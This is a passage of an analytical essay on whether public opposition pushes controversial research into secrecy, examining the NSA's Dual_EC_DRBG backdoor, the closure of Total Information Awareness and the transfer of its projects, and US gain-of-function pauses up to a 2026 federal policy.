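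Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstructed how this design became a standard. In 2003 the American delegation objected to an entire draft international standard and offered a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same P and Q. The international body accepted the design in 2005. In October 2004 NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked a colleague where Q came from. The colleague replied that there was a safer way to choose it, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and forbidden him to discuss it in public. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered.

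Outside experts disliked the generator from the start because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was slightly biased. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained publicly how someone who had chosen the points could hold a secret key to it. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held such a key, and kept the standard. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use such a poor design, but by 2013 dozens of commercial software libraries included it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid $10 million to RSA Security, a company founded by the three MIT inventors, to make the generator the default in one of its products.

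The NSA has never published k, so the evidence that it planted a back door is circumstantial, but the design, the e-mails and the leaked memos all support that conclusion. The memos describe the agency's campaign for the standard as "a challenge in finesse". In 2015 the NSA's research director admitted less than the documents suggest when he called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable" (*Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy*, 2020).

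Others could also exploit the back door. The network equipment maker Juniper used the generator with points it had chosen itself. In December 2015 it announced that an intruder had altered its source code to substitute a different point, according to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016). *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) dates this unauthorised access to between 2012 and 2015. Replacing the point was enough to take over the existing back door, so the intruder did not need to add a new kind.

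### Did losing in public cause the covert work?

Paul Kocher, who helped to design the encryption that protects web pages, told the reporters that the NSA had lost the debate over Clipper "and they went and did it anyway, without telling anyone". The digital rights group EFF (2014), which had helped to defeat Clipper, wrote that it had won in the courts, in Congress and in public opinion, and that the NSA had then "undermined them all".

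The dates fit the argument that public victories drive government work into secrecy. The White House gave up Clipper in 1996, the new spending began in 2000, and Dual_EC_DRBG was in the American delegation's draft by 2003. Clipper and the generator also had a similar purpose, which was to let people encrypt their messages while the government kept a way in. People who make this argument are right to cite the case, which supports it better than the Nevada test site or Fort Detrick does.

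But the agency had been covertly weakening encryption long before it fought and lost a public campaign over it. In 1951 the American cryptologist William Friedman met Boris Hagelin, whose Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments. The National Security Archive (2020) describes the meeting as the reported foundation of a "gentlemen's understanding" about controlling the company's machines. According to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*, they had agreed by 1953 that only friendly countries would get secure models, and American intelligence could read the rest. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970. According to a Washington Post investigation in the Daily Herald, the CIA and the NSA controlled nearly every part of its business from then on and sabotaged its algorithms.

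The NSA was also influencing civilian standards by the mid-1970s. When NIST's predecessor wanted a cipher for government computers and banks, IBM offered a design that became the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA gave an IBM engineer a security clearance and worked with him on the design. IBM had planned a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker could try them all 256 times faster than with a 64-bit key. The NSA negotiated this before Meyer wrote his letter. Inman's public statement in 1979 that the charge of NSA tampering with the standard was "totally false" was at best misleading.

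The decision to help with that standard had divided the agency. Some officials thought securing America's own communications was more important than reading other countries'. Others feared giving the world a good cipher. So even without outside critics, the NSA had a standing reason to want encryption strong enough for banks but weak enough for the agency to break.

Clipper also could not have removed the NSA's need to break codes, hack computers and interfere with products that foreigners trusted in order to read their messages. A foreign ministry or a terrorist group would hardly have bought a telephone whose keys were held by two American government offices. After the 2013 disclosures, the office of the director of national intelligence replied that the intelligence agencies would not be doing their job if they did not try to counter their adversaries' use of encryption. That explains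 the code-breaking better than it explains tampering with a standard that Americans used.

If most American products had contained Clipper or something like it, the NSA would therefore probably still have had a covert programme, but a smaller one, because it would have had less need to make secret arrangements with American companies. Clipper's public defeat also helped strong encryption to spread, which gave the agency more to break. The leaked documents that the reporters quoted describe aims and methods, but the reporters and Kocher made the link to Clipper themselves. No published budget separates what the NSA would have spent anyway from what it spent because Clipper was defeated.

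A government policy of keeping access to encrypted messages moved into secrecy, while civilian researchers carried on as before. This is not displacement of research in the strict sense, although the effect on the public was much the same. Before 1996, Congress, companies and engineers could dispute the proposal. The design of Dual_EC_DRBG was also public, but nobody could debate it properly while the NSA concealed its purpose.

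### Strong encryption in general use

But there was also a very large gain. The U.S. Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department, published a tribute, *Whitfield Diffie*, that describes the ideas of 1976 as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. People rely on them to bank, shop and send private messages. Snowden, who knew the agency's successes well, said that properly implemented strong encryption was "one of the few things that you can rely on". His files showed that some of it still defeated the NSA, which often had to break into a computer at one end of a conversation instead.

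The displacement ratio here would be the share of the access lost with Clipper that the NSA recovered covertly. Nobody can calculate it, because Clipper never came into wide use and the agency's successes are secret. For Dual_EC_DRBG alone, it was probably small. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, Rivest, who served on an expert panel that reviewed the affair, thought that few people might have used the generator and that the damage to NIST's credibility was more serious. The Bullrun programme as a whole reached much further, into chips, telephone services and private corporate networks.

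Covert access is also more dangerous than open access. A court could in principle supervise the use of Clipper's keys, and a researcher outside the government could test the chip and publish its flaws. Juniper's customers did not know there was anything to test. Still, Clipper would have stored the keys to a great many conversations in two offices, and a thief who got into both could have done enormous harm. It seems very unlikely that the covert programme harmed ordinary users more than giving the government a key to nearly all their encryption would have.

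That judgement is about privacy and security for ordinary users. An intelligence officer might count it as a loss when a hostile state's messages become unreadable, and a police officer might say the same of a criminal's. Inman changed his mind about the balance. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new cryptography more slowly than he feared. He cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter aircraft and said that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies.

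NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the disclosures and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. NIST's outside reviewers blamed weak procedures and too much reliance on the NSA. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) found that NIST was still the leading international source of cryptographic standards, partly because no credible rival appeared.

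Civilian cryptographers first exposed the back door, and their profession hardly existed when Meyer wrote to the IEEE. If the NSA had kept the subject to itself in the 1970s, few outsiders would have been able to find the back door. Even so, their warning in 2007 did not get the generator withdrawn; that took a leak of classified documents six years later.

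## Total Information Awareness, 2002 to 2006

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an office to look for terrorists in records of people's travel, banking and shopping. DARPA described the programme in speeches and published budgets, whereas the NSA had kept its work against encryption secret. Congress closed the office in September 2003 after a public outcry, and parts of the work continued under new names in a research unit at NSA headquarters. This is probably the best American example for people who think protest drives research into secrecy.

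### Finding terrorists in everyday records

John Poindexter, a retired admiral, ran the Information Awareness Office. He had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him of misleading Congress about the affair, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he and a friend, Brian Sharkey, took the idea for Total Information Awareness (TIA) to the Pentagon.

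The September 11 hijackers had taken flying lessons without much interest in taking off or landing, and had paid cash for one-way tickets. None of these acts was illegal, as the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out, but together they might have aroused suspicion. Poindexter wanted software that could search huge numbers of transactions for such patterns and only then identify the people behind them. The records would cover visa applications, car rentals, credit card purchases, medical care, education and housing. Much of this data was already in private databases, so the government would need access to it rather than new ways to collect it.

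The office had 16 research projects with a combined budget of $137.5 million for fiscal 2003, according to *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a report for Congress (Belasco, 2003). DARPA asked for $169.2 million for 2004. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that TIA cost $10 million, but that sum paid only for joining the parts into one working system. The largest share of the budget, $53 million, went to data mining, or searching large databases for patterns. One data-mining project, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, looked for connections between people, places and events in texts such as intelligence messages. Another $35.5 million went to machine translation. Genoa II, a smaller project, aimed to help teams of analysts anticipate attacks. Its predecessor first received funding in 1996.

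Most of this was unclassified, but the office worked closely with intelligence agencies from the start. Its main test site was an Army intelligence centre at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists the NSA and the CIA among the agencies taking part in the tests or planning to. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) states that the tests used only invented data and intelligence that the government already held lawfully.

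### The outcry and the closure

On 14 November 2002 the New York Times published William Safire's column "You Are a Suspect". Safire warned that the system was weeks from completion, according to City Journal's *What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, which is critical of Safire, but DARPA expected a prototype in three to five years. The office's logo, an eye on a pyramid watching the globe, and Poindexter's past added to the alarm. In Time's *How America Became a Surveillance State*, Shane Harris, a journalist who later wrote a book about the programme, blamed much of the outrage on poor public relations, but he also thought people were reacting to the scale of the plan.

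There was also a sound technical objection. Terrorists are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. One FBI estimate, which soon looked too high, put 5,000 al-Qaeda members in the United States. If the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other 290 million residents, it would produce 290,000 false suspects, and more than 98 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent. DARPA replied that analysts would check each suspect in several ways. David Jensen, one of Poindexter's researchers, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result" (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, Associated Press).

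Congress first tried to supervise the programme. In February 2003 it passed an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, that required DARPA to explain the programme in detail within 90 days or lose its funding. The amendment also required specific approval from Congress before anyone deployed a component or transferred it to another agency. It made an exception for military operations overseas and for foreign intelligence work against non-Americans. That month the Pentagon also set up two oversight boards. In May DARPA delivered its report and renamed the programme "Terrorism Information Awareness".

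In late July Wyden and another Democratic senator, Byron Dorgan, revealed that the office was also planning an online market where traders would bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August. The House's July bill would have limited only TIA's deployment, but in September negotiators from the two chambers adopted the Senate's position and cut off its funding. Wyden said the betting market had given him another reason to keep pressing, and announced that "the lights are out", according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*.

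### The exemption in Section 8131

Section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004 denied federal money to TIA, to any successor programme in any department, and to the individual components that DARPA had developed (*Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003). If Congress had stopped there, funding one of the projects at the NSA under a new name would have been illegal.

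But the same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which covered much of what Poindexter's office did. A classified annex described the tools, and the money came from the secret budget for foreign intelligence. Agencies could deploy the tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. These limits applied to the tools' use, but not to their development. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) noted that people who had seen the annex told reporters it preserved the funding for TIA's components if other agencies took them over. Similar national security exemptions appear in AI laws.

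The negotiators let a few projects stay at DARPA in the open, covering early warning of biological attacks, two kinds of war-gaming, and the language work. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counts eight projects, five of them on language, and puts DARPA's request for them at $51.2 million. The negotiators declared that none of these projects was a component of TIA, although DARPA's own budget papers had listed several as components. The ban covered every component, so the negotiators could hardly have saved the projects any other way.

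The exemption was in the published act, and some people saw its implications at once. David Sobel, general counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the closure "a positive first step" but said it would not end the government's data mining. "It drives them underground," he told IEEE Spectrum. Senator Daniel Inouye replied to such worries that the surviving classified programmes had all the usual safeguards for foreign intelligence work, Secrecy News reported in *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003). Wyden took the exemption to mean that the government would not spy on law-abiding Americans at home.

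### Basketball and Topsail

Five months after the closure, Sniffen reported that several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. Congressional officials would not say which ones. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told him that the projects that moved included some of the 18 in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, one of the most contentious parts of TIA.

Harris reported much of the rest two years later in the National Journal (2006), using internal e-mails, contract documents and unnamed intelligence sources. He found that two of the programme's most important parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small unit that paid companies and universities to do research for the intelligence agencies.

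| Project at DARPA | Later name | Purpose | Contracts that reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Awareness Prototype System | Basketball | Join the other tools into one system | $19 million, awarded in late 2002 |
| Genoa II | Topsail | Help analysts and officials anticipate attacks | $3.7 million, awarded in October 2005 |
| Some of the 18 link discovery projects | Unknown | Find hidden connections between people and events | None |

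Sharkey, who had helped Poindexter propose TIA, worked for Hicks & Associates, the firm building the prototype. When Congress withdrew the money, he e-mailed his subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward", referring to ARDA, and would let them continue much of their previous work. Another employee reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". The e-mails show that the closure led the firm to continue much of its previous work for a more secretive customer, and they are much more direct evidence of a transfer than historians usually have.

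The programmes were only partly hidden. ARDA had a website, and some of its research was unclassified. Harris recognised Basketball in a public Pentagon document because the document repeated, word for word, a description from the original TIA contract. The government had also issued a press release about the Topsail award, with wording very close to the old descriptions of Genoa II. A determined reporter could therefore trace some of the funding, but it took more than two years.

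Moving into secrecy did not guarantee that a project would last. The Pentagon document shows that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004, but Harris could not find out what happened after that. Two officials told Newsweek in February 2006 that the core of TIA survived as Topsail (reproduced in *TIA Reboots*, 2006). But the same month, a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts told Harris that the project was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds".

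Wyden asked about the transfers at a Senate hearing that February. The director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, and the head of the FBI, Robert Mueller, both said they did not know whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. Negroponte's deputy, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, said he would like to answer in closed session. The press had just revealed that the NSA was eavesdropping on Americans without warrants, so people suspected a link. Harris's documents do not show that the NSA used TIA's tools for this, and Poindexter's former deputy denied that it had done so as part of his research.

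### The privacy research

DARPA had also been paying for research on how to search private records without exposing innocent people. It budgeted about $3.9 million for this in 2003, just under 3 per cent of the office's total. At PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, a team under Teresa Lunt was designing a "privacy appliance" that would sit between the analyst and a company's database. Somebody independent of the government would run it.

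An analyst could use the appliance to check whether any records matched a suspicious pattern, but the results would at first omit names. The appliance would also block combinations of searches that might reveal someone's identity. It would release identifying details only to people with the right authority, such as a court order, and would keep a tamper-proof log of every search.

This research was still immature. The National Research Council found that its designers had not explained what analysts could usefully do with data that had been grouped to hide individuals. Protecting databases separately also doesn't guarantee privacy once someone merges them. The Pentagon's inspector general complained that none of the three main contracts for the TIA system required any work on privacy. Public alarm at first made the programme safer. The inspector general found that senior officials began to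 address privacy specifically only after Congress and the public started asking questions.

Then Congress closed the office, and PARC lost its funding. In *Total Information Awareness*, Harsha (2006) quoted his own 2004 complaint that supporters of a research moratorium had "just succeeded in driving the research underground". Harsha worked for the Computing Research Association, which represented academic computer scientists and had opposed a moratorium, so he was not neutral. But he was right about PARC. The fate of the privacy tools inside the prototype system is less certain. Harris wrote only that ARDA may have dropped them or scaled them back.

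The National Research Council, which advises the American government, reached much the same view as Harsha. It concluded that the closure immediately took the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and blocked funding for privacy research. That seems fair. The council also claimed that the closure freed the work from earlier legal restrictions, which is a little too strong because Section 8131 set its own limits on how agencies could use the tools.

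### How much moved, and who moved it

DARPA is part of the Pentagon, so TIA was a defence programme before anyone objected to it. Strictly speaking, this is therefore a case of concealment rather than displacement. That distinction may not matter much to someone worried about losing public oversight.

Budgets provide a rough estimate of how much of the stopped work moved. In fiscal 2003, the projects that later stayed at DARPA had about $71.5 million of the office's $137.5 million. Congress stopped the remaining $66 million of work there. The prototype system and Genoa II accounted for $17 million of this, or 26 per cent. If all of the link discovery work also moved, the figure rises to $31 million, or 47 per cent. These estimates assume that the projects kept their full budgets and that reporters found every transfer, both of which are uncertain.

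At a displacement ratio of 26 per cent, the closure would have raised the total risk only if the work became almost four times as dangerous in secret. At 47 per cent, the work would have had to become just over twice as dangerous. That is not implausible, because the prototype system was the core of TIA, so the work that moved was probably riskier than the average project, and it may have lost its privacy tools in the move. A project to recognise people by the way they walk ended instead of moving.

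Although the research continued, the closure blocked the use of TIA that had worried people most. In March 2003 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the department expected to hand the finished system to civilian law enforcement agencies. Section 8131 barred that for the surviving tools, so the protests did achieve something for Americans who feared that the police would search their credit card records.

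The intelligence agencies would have had secret data-mining programmes even if nobody had protested. ARDA awarded $64 million in contracts for very similar research in September 2002, two months before Safire's column, and at least six of the companies and university researchers involved had also worked for Poindexter. Congress left this programme alone. Harsha noted elsewhere that DARPA's classified funding for computer science had increased markedly between fiscal 2001 and 2004, so some of the shift towards secrecy had begun before the outcry. The Pentagon had always meant to give intelligence agencies any TIA tools that worked. Without the outcry, though, the prototype and Genoa II would probably have stayed at DARPA for several more years, with published budgets and regular questions from Congress.

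Some later accounts make the transfer sound larger than the evidence shows. Byron Tau's book *Means of Control* describes how American agencies came to rely on personal data that companies sell. The Nashua Telegraph's review of the book, *Means of Control charts the disturbing rise of a secretive US surveillance* (2024), presents this as Poindexter's data collection going "underground" under names such as Basketball. But ARDA's research was on software, and its office said it had given researchers no government or private data. Agencies can buy commercial data because the United States has no general federal privacy law, and they could have done so even if Congress had not closed Poindexter's office.

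Congress itself arranged for the work to continue. Officials at ARDA were spending money that Congress had given them for this purpose, although a message that circulated with Harris's article described the funding as "in defiance of Congress". Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that "the whole congressional action looks like a shell game". In CBS News' *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*, he acknowledged that the technology might be useful against terrorists, but said the public needed to debate where to draw the line and could not do so "behind closed doors".

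Jim Harper, who ran the privacy website Privacilla and wanted the programme ended, argued that groups like his try to kill government programmes while they are small and still in research, because large ones are too hard to kill. That argument makes sense if closing a programme ends the work, but it is weaker when the law that closes a programme also funds the work to continue in secret.

Congress could have kept the rules it made in February 2003, but it replaced them after seven months. The rules let DARPA continue the research in the open, but nobody could use the results on Americans without a further vote. They had already led to a detailed public account of the programme, with the cost and schedule of each of its most sensitive parts.

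## Gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, and the dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Universities did much of this research openly, and a civilian agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid for a large part of it, whereas Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon programme from the start. Public alarm has also halted some of the work three times since 2012, so it is the fairest test so far of displacement in the strict sense.

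### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape or be copied. The two groups replied that health officials needed to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for.

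That December a panel of outside experts advised the US government that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials then had to find a way to share those details with the scientists who needed them, but a presidential directive of 1985 made this difficult. It says agencies should restrict federally funded basic research by classifying it or not at all, so officials had no good option for work they considered too dangerous to publish but too useful to classify. In March 2012 the panel reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months, after the Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

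In the same week as the panel's vote, the government adopted a policy on dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, according to the health department (HHS). Agencies were to try mild safeguards first. If these were not enough, the agencies could end the funding or classify the research, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012) noted.

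So the government's own rules allowed it to make open research secret. People who fear displacement are right to cite this power, but its existence does not show that anyone used it. In the case that caused the most alarm, officials considered restricting the papers but eventually let the journals print them in full.

### The halts of 2012 and 2014

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt lasted a year, until January 2013, and that the US government issued new rules the following month. The signatories worked in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, China, Britain and several other countries, so few experienced laboratories were left to take over the work. In May 2013 a Chinese veterinary institute published a study of hybrid flu viruses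 that some Western scientists thought reckless. Hualan Chen, who led that group, had signed the moratorium too, so this was not a clear case of a rival filling the gap.

The next halt followed a run of accidents. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that it might have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and weeks later forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House and HHS stopped new funding for projects meant to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. They also asked scientists already doing such work to stop until a risk assessment was complete. A footnote to the announcement allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was "urgently necessary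 to protect the public health or national security" (HHS).

The pause at first stopped 21 NIH projects. NIH later exempted 10 of them, which resumed openly with NIH funding. Such exemptions weaken a moratorium, but they also remove a reason for researchers to look for money elsewhere.

Kawaoka had to suspend H5N1 studies that the government had already approved. He told NPR (2014) that long pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules, told Scientific American that it was "common sense to deliberate before you act" (*U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*).

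*Moratorium on Research Intended to Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated from past laboratory infections that each year of work on potential pandemic flu viruses in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. It put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that this risk estimate was absurdly high given his laboratory's precautions. He calculated that an escape that spread would happen less than once in billions of years.

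Their disagreement matters for displacement because the harm from moving research depends on how much riskier the new laboratory is. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, even good laboratories are dangerous, and stopping their work removes a lot of risk. If one of the 11 projects that NIH did not exempt had moved to a secret laboratory, then by the rule given earlier it would have had to become more than 11 times as dangerous to outweigh the benefit of the pause. If Fouchier is right, precautions provide nearly all of the safety, and a careless laboratory could easily be thousands of times as risky as his. Even a little displacement would then outweigh the benefit. Virologists who think their own laboratories are extremely safe therefore have more reason than their critics to worry about where a ban might send the work.

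### Waiting for NIH

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review framework under which NIH would refer the riskiest proposals to a panel inside the department. The panel reviewed only a few experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to Reason (2025).

In 2018 NIH approved projects by both Kawaoka and Fouchier under its new review. Kawaoka was probably as well placed as anyone to take his research elsewhere, since he had a second laboratory in Tokyo, and the Gates Foundation and Japanese agencies had helped to pay for his 2012 paper. Yet he applied to NIH again. He may have done some related work with other money in the meantime, and NIH grants are large enough to be worth waiting for. Still, he was the most prominent researcher in the field, and most of his colleagues probably had less chance of moving their work than he did.

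The public learned of the two approvals in February 2019, when *Science* reported them. Nothing was classified, but HHS, a civilian department, had kept the decisions to itself and had not named the reviewers or published their reasons. For outsiders who wanted to judge the risks, this was not much better than a secret programme.

The Biden administration announced a broader policy in May 2024. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, but complained that the government would still not publish details of the risky projects it assessed. "The transparency is far from transparent," he told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University who is usually more worried about rules that impede research, was also fairly positive. The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025 but never took effect. President Trump ordered a replacement the day before,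 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### Wuhan, DARPA and Boston

COVID-19 had greatly increased public alarm by then. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident. The question of displacement depends on the related claim that the American pause of 2014 pushed coronavirus research to Wuhan, not on how the virus originated.

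The dates do not support the claim that the pause moved research to Wuhan. NIH had been funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, since June 2014, four months before the pause. China had agreed with France in 2004 to build a high-containment laboratory in Wuhan. The pause also applied to American money spent abroad. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether its planned experiments were covered, accepted its argument that they were not, and set conditions. Critics can fairly say that NIH interpreted its own rule too leniently, but that would mean it failed to stop the research, not that the pause drove the research elsewhere.

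The evidence about defence agencies is mixed. In 2018 EcoHealth asked DARPA for $14 million for a project on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan institute and other partners. DARPA refused, and its assessment said the proposal had not dealt with the risks of gain-of-function research. This is some evidence against the idea that the military welcomes research that makes civilians nervous, but it comes from a single unclassified proposal. The pause had also ended by then, so it had not forced EcoHealth to ask the Pentagon for money.

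On the other hand, the United States already had somewhere to do such work in secret. In the 2000s the Department of Homeland Security set up a biodefence centre at Fort Detrick, the former germ-weapons base, partly to study how terrorists might use pathogens. Much of its research is classified. The centre predates the H5N1 dispute, but an outsider could not easily tell whether it grew afterwards. In June 2024 even the Pentagon's own inspector general could not determine how much the Pentagon had spent at foreign laboratories on research related to enhancing dangerous pathogens, because it did not track grants in enough detail.

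Work paid for with private money is easier to find, because the scientists usually publish it. In October 2022 a team at Boston University described a hybrid of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. NIH officials said they would have expected to discuss the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had not needed their permission because it had paid for the experiment itself. No ban had pushed the team away from federal money, but the episode showed how easily researchers could avoid federal review, since most American rules on risky pathogen research are conditions attached to federal grants. The main exception is a law that controls who may possess listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

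### The order of May 2025

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to end funding for such research in China and in other countries with weak oversight. The White House feared that funding under the earlier, laxer approach would spread research on pathogens to places without adequate safeguards. This reverses the displacement argument made by opponents of bans, who think that stopping the research spreads it.

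Agency heads could make exceptions to the suspension, but had to report them to the White House science office, which would review them with the national security adviser. Four days after the order, NIH was the only agency that had told its researchers what to do.

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, and later at least a few more. About half of the 40 were on tuberculosis, according to a *Science* report translated into Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause an explosive outbreak. Some of the other projects used no pathogens and studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses. An army seems unlikely to take over research of that kind. If a tuberculosis project loses its grant, probably nobody will do the work, and patients will miss out on whatever it might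 have found.

The 40 projects therefore can't count as equals in a displacement ratio, since a few of them may have carried most of the danger.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House science office approved on 20 July and the government released on 28 July, bans federal money for work on biological agents that aims at any of seven outcomes, brings one about, or runs a substantial risk of doing so:

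1. The agent does more harm. This includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses.
2. The agent defeats a useful immune response or a vaccine.
3. The agent resists treatments that doctors or farmers use, or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent is more stable, or spreads more easily.
5. The agent infects new species or different tissues.
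6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. Somebody creates or rebuilds an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Without that condition, the list would include a harmless laboratory strain that becomes resistant to a drug. Earlier rules mostly relied on lists of named pathogens, while this one can apply to any pathogen. Research done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern, but the science office is to set up a group to monitor work that combines biology with AI.

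Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls or might fall into a banned category. Doubtful projects go to a new review board, which has 90 days to recommend whether the funding agency should go ahead. The board checks that a project is not in a banned category and cannot approve one that is. It must name its members and report once a year, and it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not a concern.

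Jay Bhattacharya, the head of NIH, wrote that agencies would no longer assess their own work. That is only partly true, because the same agencies set up the board, government officials can sit on it, and its findings are recommendations.

A university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants at once and all federal life-science money for up to five years, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the university's. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to payment, so anyone who makes a false statement about it could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. If a project unexpectedly strays into a banned category, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

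The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the board and 120 days to issue detailed guidance. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that its suspended projects would stay suspended until both were in place.

### Defence, intelligence and classified projects

As written, the policy binds the military and the intelligence agencies. It covers every federal agency that conducts, funds or supports life-science research, and its definitions include scientists at government laboratories and at laboratories that contractors run for the government. It has no exemption for defence, intelligence or classified work, and no waiver for research in a banned category. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives the aim as preventing such research from being "conducted or funded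 by the United States Government".

National security has a limited role. A department head who considers a doubtful project critical to national security, and thinks its benefits exceed its risks, can ask for a faster review, which gives the board 30 days instead of 90. This is stricter than the 2014 pause, under which an agency head could exempt a project outright. It is also very different from the law that closed Total Information Awareness, in which Congress exempted much of the programme and paid for it to continue.

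This policy should therefore surprise anyone who expects a ban on civilian research to leave military research unrestricted. But it will be much harder to enforce inside a secret programme than at a university.

The main penalty is the loss of federal grants, which threatens a professor far more than an Army laboratory that gets its budget from its own department. The policy allows the development of defences against biological weapons, and officials could describe a wide range of work as defensive, as Sweden's bomb researchers and the CIA's germ-bomblet project had shown. The agency that wants a project is also among the first to judge whether it is dangerous enough to fall under the policy. The board's annual reports must leave out anything that might compromise national security, and the policy does not explain how a board with outside experts would examine a classified project. The 2025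 order creates no enforceable rights, so outsiders cannot use it to sue, and a president can change the policy without Congress's approval.

An agency determined to do banned research in secret probably could, but it would be breaking the government's own rule. The rule gives some protection because officials have to sign documents and a colleague may report them, as a CIA officer did in 1975 over the hidden toxin.

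### Virologists and their critics on the new policy

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected the day after the release that the banned categories were so broad that they would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM (2026)). Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict the results.

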